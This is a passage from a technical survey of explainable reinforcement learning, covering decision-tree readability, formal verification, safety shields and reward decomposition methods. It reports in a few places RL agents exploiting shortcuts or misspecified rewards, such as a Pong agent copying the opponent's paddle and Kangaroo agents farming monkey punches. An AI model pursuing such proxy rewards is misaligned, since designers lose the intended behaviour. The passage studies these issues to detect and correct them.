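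Kohler and colleagues then ran the unfolded policies on identical processors and measured two things that correspond to Lipton's two senses of simulatability. They used the time needed to choose an action as a proxy for the effort of working out one decision, and the program's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. Trees were more readable than neural networks when measured by time, but a neural network could be more readable when measured by size than a tree with a similar number of parameters, because a tree contains many branches that are not used in any one decision.

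No function class offered the best balance of reward and readability in every environment. By either measure, a small neural network was best on LunarLander and a tree was best on Pong. On LunarLander, policies could be made more readable up to a point without losing reward. Only policies with at least a certain level of readability solved Pong, perhaps because a simpler form prevents overfitting.

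None of the policies solved Seaquest, a submarine game with 180 inputs and 18 actions. Some fairly readable policies solved HalfCheetah, but that required a return of only 3,000. The network in Ringer and Tokic's study reached almost three times that return on the same robot, so a policy can count as solving the task and still perform far worse than a good network.

Among the successful policies, the number of inputs was the best predictor of readability, especially when readability was measured by time. Part of this relationship comes from the measurement itself, because a linear policy with 180 inputs requires 180 multiplications for every score, however easy the task is.

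### Do time and bytes measure understanding?

Unfolding trees and networks into a common format makes their speeds comparable. Without it, a comparison may mostly measure the software that runs them. In the 2024 experiments on INTERPRETER, for example, trees with 64 tests took 236 microseconds per decision as library objects and 79 as Python programs.

Counting nodes avoids this problem but creates others. A tree with 127 nodes has 63 tests, and each decision takes six of them if the tree is balanced but can take all 63 if it is a single chain. Node counts also can't be used to compare a tree with a formula, and a test that is hard to understand adds no more to the count than an easy one.

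Some tests are much harder to understand than others, even in a short program. Kohler and colleagues used INTERPRETER to copy a human expert's policy for fertilising maize, which applies three set amounts of fertiliser on days 39, 45 and 80 after sowing. The resulting program gives exactly the same actions with only five tests, and an agronomist found that the features it uses make sense. But one test checks whether nitrogen minus the number of days since planting is below −17.5, and another checks whether nitrogen minus biomass is below −930.64. A reader would struggle to recover the three dates from these tests.

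Neither running time nor size in bytes reliably measures how easily a person can understand a program. Multiplying by 30.830 is harder than multiplying by 2 for most people, but not for a processor. Replacing `s[0]` with `position` makes a program easier to read but longer in bytes. Both measures can also miss errors, since the published MountainCar program that pushes the wrong way would get almost the same scores as a corrected version.

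Kohler and colleagues support their measures by comparing them with earlier research. The time measure agrees with studies in which people found trees easier to understand than equations, and the size measure agrees with Lipton's argument that a compact network can be more transparent than a deep tree. This is weak support, because either ranking of trees and networks would have matched some earlier work. The measures are better treated as estimates of how much there is to read. Having more to read limits understanding, but a short policy can still be hard to understand.

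### Pruning until the return falls

A large tree can often lose many of its branches before its return suffers. On most of their tasks, Ringer and Tokic found that the return declined slowly as they pruned and then dropped sharply below a certain size. They decide whether to keep each cut with what they call a non-inferiority test. In medicine, such a test checks that a new treatment is not worse than the old one by more than a set margin, after allowing for chance. Their version is a threshold on the average return:

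$$R_{\min,i} = \min\big(\max(R_{i-1} - \Delta,\ \Phi),\ R_{\text{base}} - \Delta\big)$$

$R_{\text{base}}$ is the original tree's return, $R_{i-1}$ is the return after the last accepted cut, $\Delta$ is the loss allowed per cut and $\Phi$ is the lowest acceptable return. Suppose the original tree's return is 200, $\Delta$ is 10 and $\Phi$ is 160. The first cut must leave a return of at least 190. If it leaves 191, the next cut must leave at least 181, so a series of small losses can bring the return down to 160.

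This threshold doesn't account for random variation in returns, which in the lunar-landing task with continuous controls was 90 points or more around the average. If each tree ran for 100 episodes, the difference between two averages would have a standard error of about 13 points, which is more than 5% of the original tree's return. So with a 5% tolerance, the method would accept some harmful cuts and reject some harmless ones. A conventional non-inferiority test would accept a cut only if the whole confidence interval for the loss lay within the margin.

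### Proving what a policy will do

The 31-node tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted for simplified Pong played perfectly in test games, and only a formal check revealed its flaw. In this version, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen and a wall replaces the opponent. The screen is 20 units high and the ball moves vertically by at least 1 unit per step, so it should return to the top half within 40 steps. If it does so from every starting point in the top half when the tree controls the paddle, the tree never loses, because the same argument applies after each return.

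As a formula, the claim is

$$\left(\bigwedge_{t=1}^{40}\phi_t\right)\wedge\psi_0\ \Rightarrow\ \bigvee_{t=1}^{40}\psi_t$$

Here $\psi_t$ means that the ball is in the top half at step $t$, and $\phi_t$ means that step $t$ follows from the previous one according to the game's physics and the tree's choice of action. The symbol $\wedge$ means "and"; $\vee$ means "or". An automated solver looks for a case where the left side is true and the right side is false. If none exists, the claim holds for every possible start, including the infinitely many that nobody has tested.

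In the solver's counterexample, the ball was near the edge of the screen and got past the paddle while the paddle moved back and forth. Bastani and colleagues found that they could fix this by adding a test to the tree or by making the paddle one unit longer without changing the tree. With either repair, the solver proved that the tree never loses, and every check took less than five seconds.

They had no exact model of the real Atari game's physics, so they could not prove that a tree always wins. Instead, they measured *robustness*, the largest error in the inputs that is certain to leave the action unchanged. If a car swerves whenever the gap ahead is under 20 metres and the gap is now 18 metres, the decision to swerve is robust to any error smaller than 2 metres. For a tree, robustness is the distance from the current state to the nearest leaf with a different action, which can be calculated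 by checking every such leaf.

Checking the 769-node Pong tree took under three seconds for each of five states. A specialised tool for checking a neural network took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. It also located the limit less precisely.

The verification times come from two different policies, because Bastani and colleagues trained a separate network for this test. They also used different software for the tree and the network, which Kohler and colleagues cite as a reason not to use verification times to compare readability across classes. Within a class, verification time also depends on the policy's size. The 7,967-node tree that DAgger produced for Pong took 36 to 40 seconds per state.

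### Finding and correcting a wrong goal

Reading a policy can also reveal that it wins for the wrong reason. Delfosse and colleagues inspected a SCoBots tree for Atari Pong and saw that it moved its paddle according to the height of the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. The opponent follows the ball with a slight delay, so the heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball are more than 99% correlated. Copying the opponent therefore wins as long as the opponent behaves as usual.

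Hiding the opponent's paddle while the opponent kept playing reduced both the SCoBots agent and conventional deep agents to the level of random play. Saliency maps of the deep agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which seemed a sensible basis for playing. The tree could not prove anything about the deep agents, but reading it suggested the experiment that revealed their reliance on the opponent's paddle.

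Hiding a paddle also makes the image unfamiliar, which might itself confuse a deep agent. A second version of the game avoids this problem by leaving the paddle visible but stopping it after it returns the ball. Kohler and colleagues report that many policies fail in this version too.

Delfosse and colleagues corrected their agent by removing the opponent from its inputs and retraining it. It could then play with or without a visible opponent. INTERPRETER's Pong program used the opponent's height in only one of its six tests, so Kohler and colleagues replaced that height with the ball's. Without retraining, the edited program played as well as before in the normal game and no longer failed when the opponent stopped moving.

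Sometimes a policy's faults come from its reward. According to the manual for Seaquest, players should rescue divers, but the agent is rewarded for killing enemies and not for each diver it picks up. The original INTERPRETER program rescued at least one diver in 18.6% of runs. Kohler and colleagues added one line at the top of the program that sends the submarine up when the first diver's recorded horizontal position is above zero, and the figure rose to 98.5%. These figures measure only diver rescues, not how the edit affected the rest of the game.

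Such edits work when the desired behaviour can be written as a simple condition. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but agents earn more by staying at the bottom and punching monkeys. Climbing takes a long sequence of moves, so Delfosse and colleagues changed the reward instead, adding a bonus based on the mother's distance from the joey. After retraining, the agent completed the level every time.

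### Explaining the safety rules and keeping the network

In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) keep the network and explain only the safety restrictions on it, which avoids the performance loss from replacing the network with a tree. A separate component called a *shield* blocks dangerous actions and lets the network choose among the rest. The shield can still reduce the return by blocking a rewarding action, but that loss comes from the safety rules, not from making them readable.

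To build a shield, they need a model of the environment and a definition of what counts as unsafe. The risk of an action over the next $h$ steps is

$$\text{risk}(s,a,h) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\text{risk}(s',h-1)$$

where $\text{risk}(s',h-1)$ is the chance of a violation if the agent acts as safely as possible from state $s'$. The shield blocks actions whose risk exceeds a chosen limit. If every action exceeds it, the shield allows only the safest one.

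Users get up to three explanations. The first is a tree that classifies the current state as safe, critical, dangerous or already unsafe. In critical and dangerous states, a second tree shows which actions the shield allows. If users ask why the shield blocked an action, a third diagram shows how that action could lead to a violation. For example, if a car at position 3 keeps its speed, it will be at position 5 after one step, which is too late to brake for an obstacle at position 7.

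The first two trees reproduce the shield exactly, so they avoid the errors of a tree that only approximates a network, but they are only as accurate as the model of the environment. They also don't explain why the network chose one permitted action over another, such as changing lanes when it could have stayed in its lane.

Using several trees helped more when the shield was more complicated. For a three-lane highway with variable speed, the shield was a table with 232,216 entries, and a single tree needed 555 nodes to represent it. The new method's first tree had 57 nodes, and its second averaged about 45. When the car's speed was fixed, a single tree needed only 18 nodes, and the new method's first tree had 17. Rieder and colleagues measured readability by tree size and have not yet tested the explanations on users.

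## How does splitting the reward explain a choice between two actions?

The trees that explain a safety shield show which actions a network may choose from, but not why it picks one of them. Reward decomposition explains the choice by splitting the reward into types, such as speed and collisions, and comparing what the agent expects to gain or lose in each type from each action. The policy can remain a neural network.

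### Every part has to assume the same policy

The designer first writes the reward as a sum of types, $R(s,a)=\sum_c R_c(s,a)$. Substituting this sum into the definition of the action value gives

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\sum_c R_c(s_t,a_t)\Big]=\sum_c\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t R_c(s_t,a_t)\Big]=\sum_c Q^\pi_c(s,a)$$

where the agent starts in state $s$ and takes action $a$. The middle step works because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. Each $Q^\pi_c$ is a *component Q-value*, the part of the action value that comes from one type of reward.

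The same policy $\pi$ appears in every term. For the car behind the lorry, staying was worth 8.5 for speed and −2.7 for collisions, and both figures assume that the car swerves at the next step. If the collision part were instead calculated for a car that never swerves, it would be 0. Staying would then seem to be worth 8.5 in total, more than the 6 for swerving, but that total would combine the speed of a car that changes lanes with the safety of one that doesn't. The car would therefore stay, face the same choice at the next step and stay again, and end up with a return of 4.

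### How separate learners can wait for ever

Early work on decomposition had aims other than explanation. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2003), Russell and Zimdars gave each type of reward to a separate learner. Each learner reported its Q-values to a central arbitrator, which chose the action with the highest total. Russell and Zimdars showed that the whole system reaches an optimal policy if the learners are trained with Sarsa, which estimates the value of the policy the agent is actually following. With Q-learning, each learner estimates the value of its own best policy instead, and the whole system can perform worse than it should.

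van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, nevertheless used separate Q-learning in the basic version of their method, HRA. They wanted faster learning and were willing to accept a policy that was good but not optimal. If an agent collects fruit, for example, the value of one fruit depends only on where the agent is and whether that fruit is still there. This is much easier to learn than the value of all the fruit together.

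Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, were the first to study decomposition mainly as a way to explain agents. They compared HRA with two methods that they called drSARSA and drQ ("dr" stands for "decomposed reward"). After the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives $r_c$ of each type and reaches state $s'$, all three methods make the same kind of update:

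$$Q_c(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q_c(s,a)+\alpha\big[r_c+\gamma\,Q_c(s',a')\big]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far each update moves the old estimate. The methods differ only in which next action $a'$ they use to estimate future reward.

| Method | Next action $a'$ | Policy that the component values describe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HRA | The best action for type $c$ alone | A different policy for each type |
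| drSARSA | The action the agent takes next, including random exploration | The policy followed during training |
| drQ | The action with the highest total over all types | The policy that always takes the action with the highest total |

Suppose an agent can go left, which earns 10 points of type A, or right, which earns 8 points of type B. Either action ends the episode. The agent can also wait, which earns nothing and leaves it where it was. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9, and for drSARSA, suppose the agent picks an action at random 10% of the time during training. The table gives the values that each method eventually learns, with type A first and type B second.

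| Action | HRA | drSARSA | drQ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left | 10 + 0 = 10 | 10 + 0 = 10 | 10 + 0 = 10 |
| Right | 0 + 8 = 8 | 0 + 8 = 8 | 0 + 8 = 8 |
| Wait | 9 + 7.2 = 16.2 | 8.66 + 0.25 = 8.91 | 9 + 0 = 9 |

In HRA, the type A value of waiting is calculated as if the agent will go left next, and the type B value as if it will go right next. The agent can't do both, but the total of 16.2 includes both rewards. The agent therefore waits, faces the same values again, and keeps waiting forever without earning anything.

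drQ calculates both values on the assumption that the agent will go left next, because left has the higher total of the two actions that earn anything. Waiting is then worth 9 for type A and nothing for type B, so the agent goes left immediately.

drSARSA also goes left. However, its estimate for waiting includes 0.25 points of type B, because the agent sometimes went right by accident during training. After training, agents usually stop exploring, so this one would never collect those points. Juozapaitis and colleagues note that reducing exploration does not solve the problem, because the agent needs to try inferior actions to learn accurate values for them, and an explanation has to compare the chosen action with an inferior one.

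Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) analysed the HRA problem in general in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*. HRA adds up the best value for each type, when it should find the action with the best sum. The sum of the separate best values is never smaller than the best sum, and it is larger whenever the types favour different actions. They call a state an *attractor* if this overestimate keeps the agent from ever reaching a goal. In the example, waiting has a total of $18\gamma$, so the agent waits whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.56. A lower discount factor would fix this case but would also make the agent give less weight to distant rewards.

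Attractors can also occur when all the types of reward are alike. Laroche and colleagues describe an agent next to a wall with three pieces of fruit around it, each two steps away. Moving towards one piece takes the agent further from the other two. With $\gamma=0.9$, bumping into the wall is worth $3\times0.9^2=2.43$ under HRA, while moving towards any piece is worth $0.9+2\times0.9^3=2.36$. The agent therefore keeps bumping into the wall.

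HRA is best known for its results in the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, where it scored 25,304 points from a fixed start, compared with 15,693 for a human player and 6,673 for the best earlier method. This version valued every object on the screen for a player that moves at random from then on, instead of using a separate best policy for each type. Because all the values describe the same random policy, they do not create attractors, and choosing the best action by these values worked well. They would still make poor explanations, because they measure how dangerous a ghost is to a player moving at random.

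### What the drQ theorem guarantees

Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that drQ's component values converge, with probability 1, to the true component values of the optimal policy. Like the convergence proof for ordinary Q-learning, their proof assumes that the agent updates every state-action pair infinitely often and that the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace.

Adding up drQ's updates gives an ordinary Q-learning update, so the proof is easier for the totals than for the separate components. Early in training, the action with the highest total keeps changing, so the component updates target the values of a changing policy. Juozapaitis and colleagues show that after a finite number of updates the component updates become a *contraction*, which means that each application brings the estimates closer to a single fixed point, the correct set of component values.

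The theorem covers only the tabular case, in which the agent stores a separate number for each combination of state, action and type of reward. Most agents that need explaining use neural networks, where changing the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others. Juozapaitis and colleagues extended drQ to deep Q-networks, but the theorem does not apply to that version.

Correct component values also depend on which optimal policy the agent follows. If going right in the example earned 10 points instead of 8, going left and going right would be equally good. Waiting would still be worth 9 points, but they would be type A if the agent later goes left and type B if it later goes right.

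### From component values to reasons

To explain why an agent prefers action $a_1$ to action $a_2$, one subtracts their component Q-values:

$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2)=Q_c(s,a_1)-Q_c(s,a_2)$$

The resulting list of numbers is the *reward difference explanation* (RDX). A positive number is an advantage of $a_1$, and a negative number is a disadvantage. Suppose a delivery robot is choosing between two routes, and the first route's values minus the second's are +6 for reaching the goal, +5 for safety, +1 for comfort, −7 for time and −2 for fuel. The total is +3, so the robot takes the first route.

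An RDX becomes hard to read when there are many types of reward. The team behind an agent for the video game Dota 2, for example, used more than ten. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore also define a *minimal sufficient explanation* (MSX), which picks out the reasons that settle the choice. For the delivery robot, it works as follows:

1. Add up the disadvantages: $7+2=9$.
2. Find the smallest set of advantages that adds up to more than 9. Goal and safety together make 11, and no single advantage is enough. This set is MSX⁺.
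3. Leave out the smallest advantage in the set. Without safety, 6 remains. This is the *just-insufficient advantage*.
4. Find the smallest set of disadvantages that adds up to more than 6. Time alone makes 7, so MSX⁻ contains only time.

The explanation is that the first route is better for reaching the goal and for safety, and that these two advantages together outweigh the extra time. It includes time to show why both advantages are necessary, since neither the 6 for the goal nor the 5 for safety would alone outweigh the disadvantage of 7. The explanation leaves out comfort and fuel.

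If the chosen action is better in every respect, both sets are empty. At the other extreme, an MSX may include every reason, which makes it no shorter than the full list. A small change in the estimates can also change the explanation, even if the robot still chooses the same route. If the advantage in safety were 3.1, the explanation would still be goal and safety against time. At 2.9, goal and safety would add up to only 8.9, and the explanation would have to include all five reasons.

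An RDX can also explain a slightly different choice from the one a person has in mind. For the car behind the lorry, the differences between swerving and staying are +0.5 for speed and −0.3 for collisions. Both are small because a car that stays will swerve one step later. A passenger who asks why the car didn't stay behind the lorry probably means for the rest of the journey. The differences would then be +5 for speed and −3 for collisions, but calculating them requires the component values of a second policy, which the agent may never have learned.

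### What the split revealed in two small tasks

Juozapaitis and colleagues first tested the three methods in Cliffworld, a grid with treasure, gold, cliffs and a monster. Cliffs cost 10 points, gold earns 10, and the two treasures earn 1 and 15. An episode ends when the agent reaches a treasure, a cliff or the monster. (The text gives the monster's penalty as −20 and a caption gives it as −2, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess which value produced the results.)

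Cliffworld's grid is small enough to calculate the true component values exactly. The neural-network versions of drQ and drSARSA learned the optimal policy, and their component values nearly matched the true ones. HRA did not learn a good policy, and its component values stayed far from the true values of the policy it followed. Cliffworld is an easy test of accuracy, though, because each network was linear and received only a marker for the agent's cell, which amounts to storing a table of values.

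The component values also showed why HRA failed. In the cell directly below a treasure, the HRA agent moved right into a wall and stayed there until the episode ran out. Its values for treasure were reasonable, but it also predicted gold from every action except moving up to the treasure. The values for each reward were calculated as if the agent would go for that reward next. Moving up would end the episode and rule out the gold, so bumping into the wall had the highest total, just as waiting did in the earlier example.

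The second task was Lunar Lander, in which the agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it on a pad. The reward includes 100 points for a safe landing, a penalty of 100 for a crash and a penalty for using fuel. It also includes *shaping rewards*, which designers add to guide the agent while it learns. Here they depend on the craft's angle, speed and distance from the pad, and on whether its legs touch the ground.

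drQ and drSARSA both learned to land consistently. Yet the shaping rewards almost entirely determined their decisions. Near the landing pad, for example, one would expect the risk of a crash to be the main reason for firing the main engine. The MSX instead consisted mainly of speed and distance from the pad. Juozapaitis and colleagues found the same pattern at most other decision points. A designer who cares about safe landings would want to know this, because the agent might behave badly in situations where the shaping rewards are a poor guide to landing safely.

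HRA's component values exposed a fault in training. Some types of reward in Lunar Lander, such as the penalty for high speed, can never be positive, so their component Q-values can't be positive either, but HRA estimated very large positive values for them. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced the problem to Adam, a common algorithm that adjusts a network's weights and adapts its step size during training. Early in training, Adam produced small positive estimates. These errors grew because each update uses earlier estimates as part of its target. An ordinary agent would have hidden the fault because it estimates only a total, which can properly be positive when it includes landing bonuses.

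### Agents with a separate actor

drQ has to compare the totals of all available actions. This is practical when there are four actions, but a robot that sets the force in each of its joints has infinitely many. Such agents often use actor-critic methods, which train a policy, the actor, towards actions to which the critic gives higher Q-values.

MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, adapted decomposition to these methods. The critic has a separate output for each type of reward, trained on that reward. The algorithm adds up the outputs before adjusting the actor. They mainly used soft actor-critic (SAC), which also rewards the agent for varying its actions at random. This bonus needs its own component, or the parts would not add up to the value that trains the actor.

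Unlike using a small decision tree, splitting the reward does not restrict the policy. It can still reduce performance, because the critic has to predict several numbers instead of one. MacGlashan and colleagues' simplest version did significantly worse than ordinary SAC, partly because of how it guarded against overestimates. SAC trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, and the simplest version did this separately for each type of reward. Suppose one critic estimates 9 for speed and −3 for collisions, and the other estimates 8 and −1. Their totals are 6 and 7, so ordinary SAC would use 6. Taking the lower estimate for each type gives 8 and −3, a total of 5, which is lower than either critic's total. The improved version, SAC-D, takes the values for every type from the critic with the lower total.

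Another version adds CAGrad, a method for balancing training when the components call for conflicting changes to the network's weights. MacGlashan and colleagues compared the methods on eight simulated control tasks. The training speeds come from one of them, a two-legged robot on an obstacle course.

| Method | Performance compared with SAC | Training steps per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAC | – | 174 |
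| SAC-D | Similar or slightly lower on most tasks, much lower on Ant | 142 |
| SAC-D with CAGrad | Slightly higher overall, but more variable | 26 |

An agent with component values can perform as well as one without them, but the most reliable version trained at about a seventh of the speed.

SAC-D failed on Ant, a four-legged robot, because Ant's episodes rarely end early. The critic therefore had few examples of an early ending, when all future rewards and penalties stop at once, and made very large errors on them. Ordinary SAC may be less affected because the lost reward for moving forward partly cancels the avoided penalty for moving the joints. When MacGlashan and colleagues removed early endings from the task, the gap between the two methods became much smaller.

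An RDX needs two particular actions to compare, which is awkward when actions vary continuously. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore introduced a measure called *influence*:

$$I_c(s)=\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_a Q(s,a)-\nabla_a Q_{\neg c}(s,a)\big\|$$

Here $Q_{\neg c}$ is the total without component $c$, $\nabla_a$ is the slope as the action changes, and $\lambda$ is a step size. The two totals differ only by component $c$, so influence measures how steeply that component changes near the chosen action. Even a large component has no influence if it is the same for every action.

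Influence is less useful when there are few components. If an action lies exactly at the peak of the total, the slopes of the components cancel. With only two components, the slopes must be equal and opposite, so each accounts for half of the influence regardless of how important it is.

In Lunar Lander, the shaping rewards for position, angle and speed kept a large influence throughout training, which supported the earlier finding about them. For the two-legged robot, the penalty for falling had the most influence early in training and the reward for moving forward had little, which suggested that the robot was learning to stand still. When MacGlashan and colleagues reduced the weight of the falling penalty to 0.01 and gradually raised it towards 1, the robot made more progress early in training.

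They also compared component values with the rewards agents later received. In Lunar Lander, the predicted landing bonus was wrong after touchdown. The simulator waits many steps before awarding the bonus, and the agent's observations do not change during the wait, so the critic could not predict how soon the bonus would arrive. After they added an input showing how long the craft had been still, the typical error in predicting the bonus near the end of an episode fell from 5.61 to 1.05 points.

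Multiplying each component value by a new weight shows how a change in priorities would affect the value of the current policy, but not what a retrained agent would do. If collisions counted three times as much for the car behind the lorry, swerving would be worth $9-9=0$ and staying would be worth $8.5-8.1=0.4$. But an agent retrained with the new weights would stay behind the lorry permanently, which is worth 4. The old component values don't show this because they are calculated on the assumption that the car will swerve at the next step.

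### Later uses

Several later systems put component values into words. In *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained a robot arm to pick up objects of a given shape in a given order of colours, with one reward component for shape and one for colour. Its actions are whole movements, such as grasping the object at a particular point. The choice of one cube over another is easier to explain than a move to the left, which could be the start of many different plans. A template turns the component values into sentences, and a language model answers questions about them.

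A language model that is given an RDX can pass on errors in it. In a published example, the chosen cube scores 0.557 for colour and 0.516 for shape, and another cube scores 0.577 and 0.426. The chosen cube scores 0.02 lower for colour and 0.09 higher for shape. But the RDX supplied to the language model gives the difference for shape as −0.09, which would make the chosen cube worse on both. Software could catch this mistake by checking that the differences add up to the difference between the totals.

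*TalkToAgent* (2025) also uses a language model to split the reward. The model receives a description of the system and the reward function as Python code, and returns a version of the function that gives each component separately under its own name. Testing whether the new components add up to the original reward is simple, but it is harder to test whether a name such as "safety" accurately describes the calculation behind it.

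*Strategy Masking* (2025) uses reward decomposition to build guardrails for agents that learn Q-values. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) further divides each component by when the reward is expected to arrive.

In *TREX*, Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) explain trade-offs between objectives without splitting Q-values. They study robots that accept different weights for two objectives, such as speed and saving energy. For each set of weights, they record 25 episodes, cut them into 20-step pieces, and group similar pieces into clusters. They then train one small network to imitate the robot from all the recordings, and others from the same recordings, each with a different cluster left out. If leaving out a cluster raises the return for one objective and lowers it for the other, the behaviour in that cluster probably affects the trade-off.

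The clearest results came from HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, with equal weights for speed and energy:

| Training data | Return for speed | Return for saving energy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All clusters | 1,781 | 2,129 |
| Without cluster 0 | 2,387 | 1,813 |
| Without cluster 1 | 2,206 | 2,004 |
| Without cluster 2 | 1,273 | 2,360 |

In the recordings, the robot took small, slow hops in cluster 0 and longer, faster strides in clusters 1 and 2. The results for clusters 0 and 2 fit these descriptions. (Rajapakse and colleagues reverse the result for cluster 0 in their discussion, but their table matches their description of the recordings.) The result for cluster 1 is harder to explain, because removing fast strides should not make the robot faster. When speed had three times the weight of energy, removing any one cluster changed the returns by less than 5%.

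TREX also relies on the first imitation network being a good substitute for the robot's own policy, and this was not always true. For a swimming robot with most of the weight on energy, the imitation network's return for speed was 70 and the original policy's was 51. That gap is nearly as large as the biggest effect of removing a cluster, which lowered the return from 70 to 50. The tables also don't show how much the results would vary if the networks were retrained.

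TREX estimates how a recurring behaviour, such as hopping, affects each objective over an entire episode, whereas an RDX compares two actions at a single moment.

### Do expected rewards explain the network's choice?

One objection to reward decomposition is that component values show what the agent expects but not how its network computes a choice. The strength of this objection depends on how the agent uses the values.

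A drQ agent adds up its component values and takes the action with the highest total. The delivery robot preferred its route by 3 points, so if its safety estimate for that route fell by 4, it would take the other one. The component values therefore determine the choice, and an RDX is faithful to this last step. An RDX does not explain how the network computed those values. Two cars could have identical component values even if one recognised lorries by their shape and the other by their brake lights, and only the second would be in danger behind a lorry with broken lights.

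The connection is weaker in an actor-critic agent. The critic's values guide the actor's training, but the trained actor chooses actions without using them. An imperfectly trained actor may also choose an action that doesn't have the highest critic value. MacGlashan and colleagues add that the connection is weaker still when a method trains the policy on observed returns instead of estimated Q-values.

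One could also train component values for a finished policy of any kind, including a decision tree. These values could accurately describe the rewards that the policy's actions lead to, even though the policy didn't use them to choose those actions.

It is easier to check whether the expectations are accurate. They can be compared with exact values, as in Cliffworld, or with the rewards that follow, as in Lunar Lander. But an accurate expectation can depend on the wrong information. The Pong agent that followed its opponent's paddle won its games, so splitting its reward into points won and points lost could have produced accurate values for both. Those values would have shown that the agent expected to win more points by moving up, but not that this expectation depended on the opponent's paddle.

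## How can an action value be split when the reward has no natural parts?

In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, Lin, Lam and Fern (2020) built a two-player strategy game called Tug of War inside StarCraft II. Each player has one base in the top lane and one in the bottom lane. Every 30 seconds, the players buy buildings that produce soldiers, who advance along their lane and attack. The first player to destroy an enemy base wins. If neither player does so within 40 rounds, the player whose base has the lowest health loses.

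The agent's reward depends only on whether it wins. Suppose a win is worth 1, anything else is worth 0 and there is no discounting, so a Q-value is the chance of winning. If building in the top lane is worth 0.54 and building in the bottom lane is worth 0.20, the RDX (the list of differences in value for each type of reward) has a single entry, +0.34, which is just the difference between the two Q-values. To explain the choice, one has to split the Q-value by something other than reward type.

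### By time

Every Q-value adds up rewards from different moments, so one can always separate them by when they arrive:

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\sum_{h=0}^{N-1}\gamma^h\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_{t+h}]+\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=N}^{\infty}\gamma^h r_{t+h}\Big]$$

where the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ at time $t$. Each of the first $N$ parts is the discounted reward expected at one step, and the last part covers everything later.

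Suppose a robot can deliver a small parcel now for 8.1 points or a large one two steps later for 10 points. With $\gamma=0.9$, the large parcel is worth $0.81\times10=8.1$, so the two actions have equal Q-values. Splitting each value by the time step when the reward arrives gives (8.1, 0, 0) for the small parcel and (0, 0, 8.1) for the large one. A supervisor who doubts that the battery will last two more steps can see from this split that the large parcel's value depends on it lasting.

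*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) presents temporal reward decomposition, which modifies a deep Q-network to output all $N+1$ parts for each action. The agent adds up each action's parts and takes the action with the highest total, so the parts sum exactly to the Q-value it uses.

During training, the target for the first part is the reward the agent has just received. The target for each later part is the discounted prediction one place earlier in the next state's list, because a reward four steps away now will be three steps away from the next state. As in drQ, all the targets assume that the agent will next take the action with the highest total. When only the total was trained, the parts failed to converge to the right values, presumably because many different lists have the same sum.

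Towers and colleagues retrained existing Atari agents to make these predictions. With $N=25$, the new agents scored 399 in Breakout, 1,444 in Space Invaders and 2,756 in Ms. Pac-Man, compared with 387, 1,324 and 2,433 for the originals. These scores come from one random seed, and the new agents had up to five million extra training steps, so the split probably didn't cause the improvement. It doesn't seem to have hurt performance much either, though training ran about 10% slower.

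In Seaquest, the difference in expected reward between firing and doing nothing was a positive spike followed by a negative one, after which the two predictions agreed. The prediction for doing nothing apparently includes firing soon afterwards, much as the car that stayed behind the lorry would swerve one step later. The plot therefore explains why the agent fires now instead of a moment later, but not why it fires at all.

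*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* describes a method that leaves the agent alone and trains separate predictors afterwards, so the agent's return cannot change. The predictors can forecast any outcome $o$ at each future step $h$:

$$O_h^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[o(s_h,a_h,s_{h+1})\mid s_0=s,\ a_0=a]$$

If $o$ is 1 when an event happens and 0 otherwise, $O_h$ is the probability that the event happens $h$ steps from now. When every event has a fixed reward, multiplying each event's probability by its reward and adding up the products gives the expected reward for that step.

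In the test task, a taxi has to pick up a passenger and reach a destination before running out of fuel. On each move, the taxi uses one unit of fuel and has a 10% chance of getting stuck in traffic. With 10 units of fuel, the predictors gave a high probability of a pickup after four or five steps and a drop-off after about ten. With 9 units, they predicted that the taxi would refuel first and pick up the passenger only after about 18 steps. The forecasts therefore showed the fuel level at which the policy changes its plan. With 10 units, they also gave a small chance of refuelling, because the taxi heads for the petrol station if it meets traffic early.

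The method stops at a fixed horizon $H$. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the part it leaves out can be as large as $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$. With $H=30$ and $\gamma=0.9$, that is 0.42 out of a possible 10. With $\gamma=0.99$, it is 74 out of a possible 100, so the explanation could miss most of the value. Towers and colleagues avoid this by keeping the remainder as the last part.

The predictors were also separate from the Q-values that controlled the taxi, so their forecasts matched those values only approximately. The mean squared errors were at most about 0.0006, but the largest error in a probability was about 0.28 for actions the policy chose and 0.78 for actions it did not. Contrastive questions always involve an action the policy did not choose, so a few answers could be badly wrong.

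In Tug of War, splitting the action value by time would show when the agent expects to win but not how. One could also forecast events such as damage to a base, but the agent would not use those forecasts to choose its actions.

### By forecasts that the agent has to use

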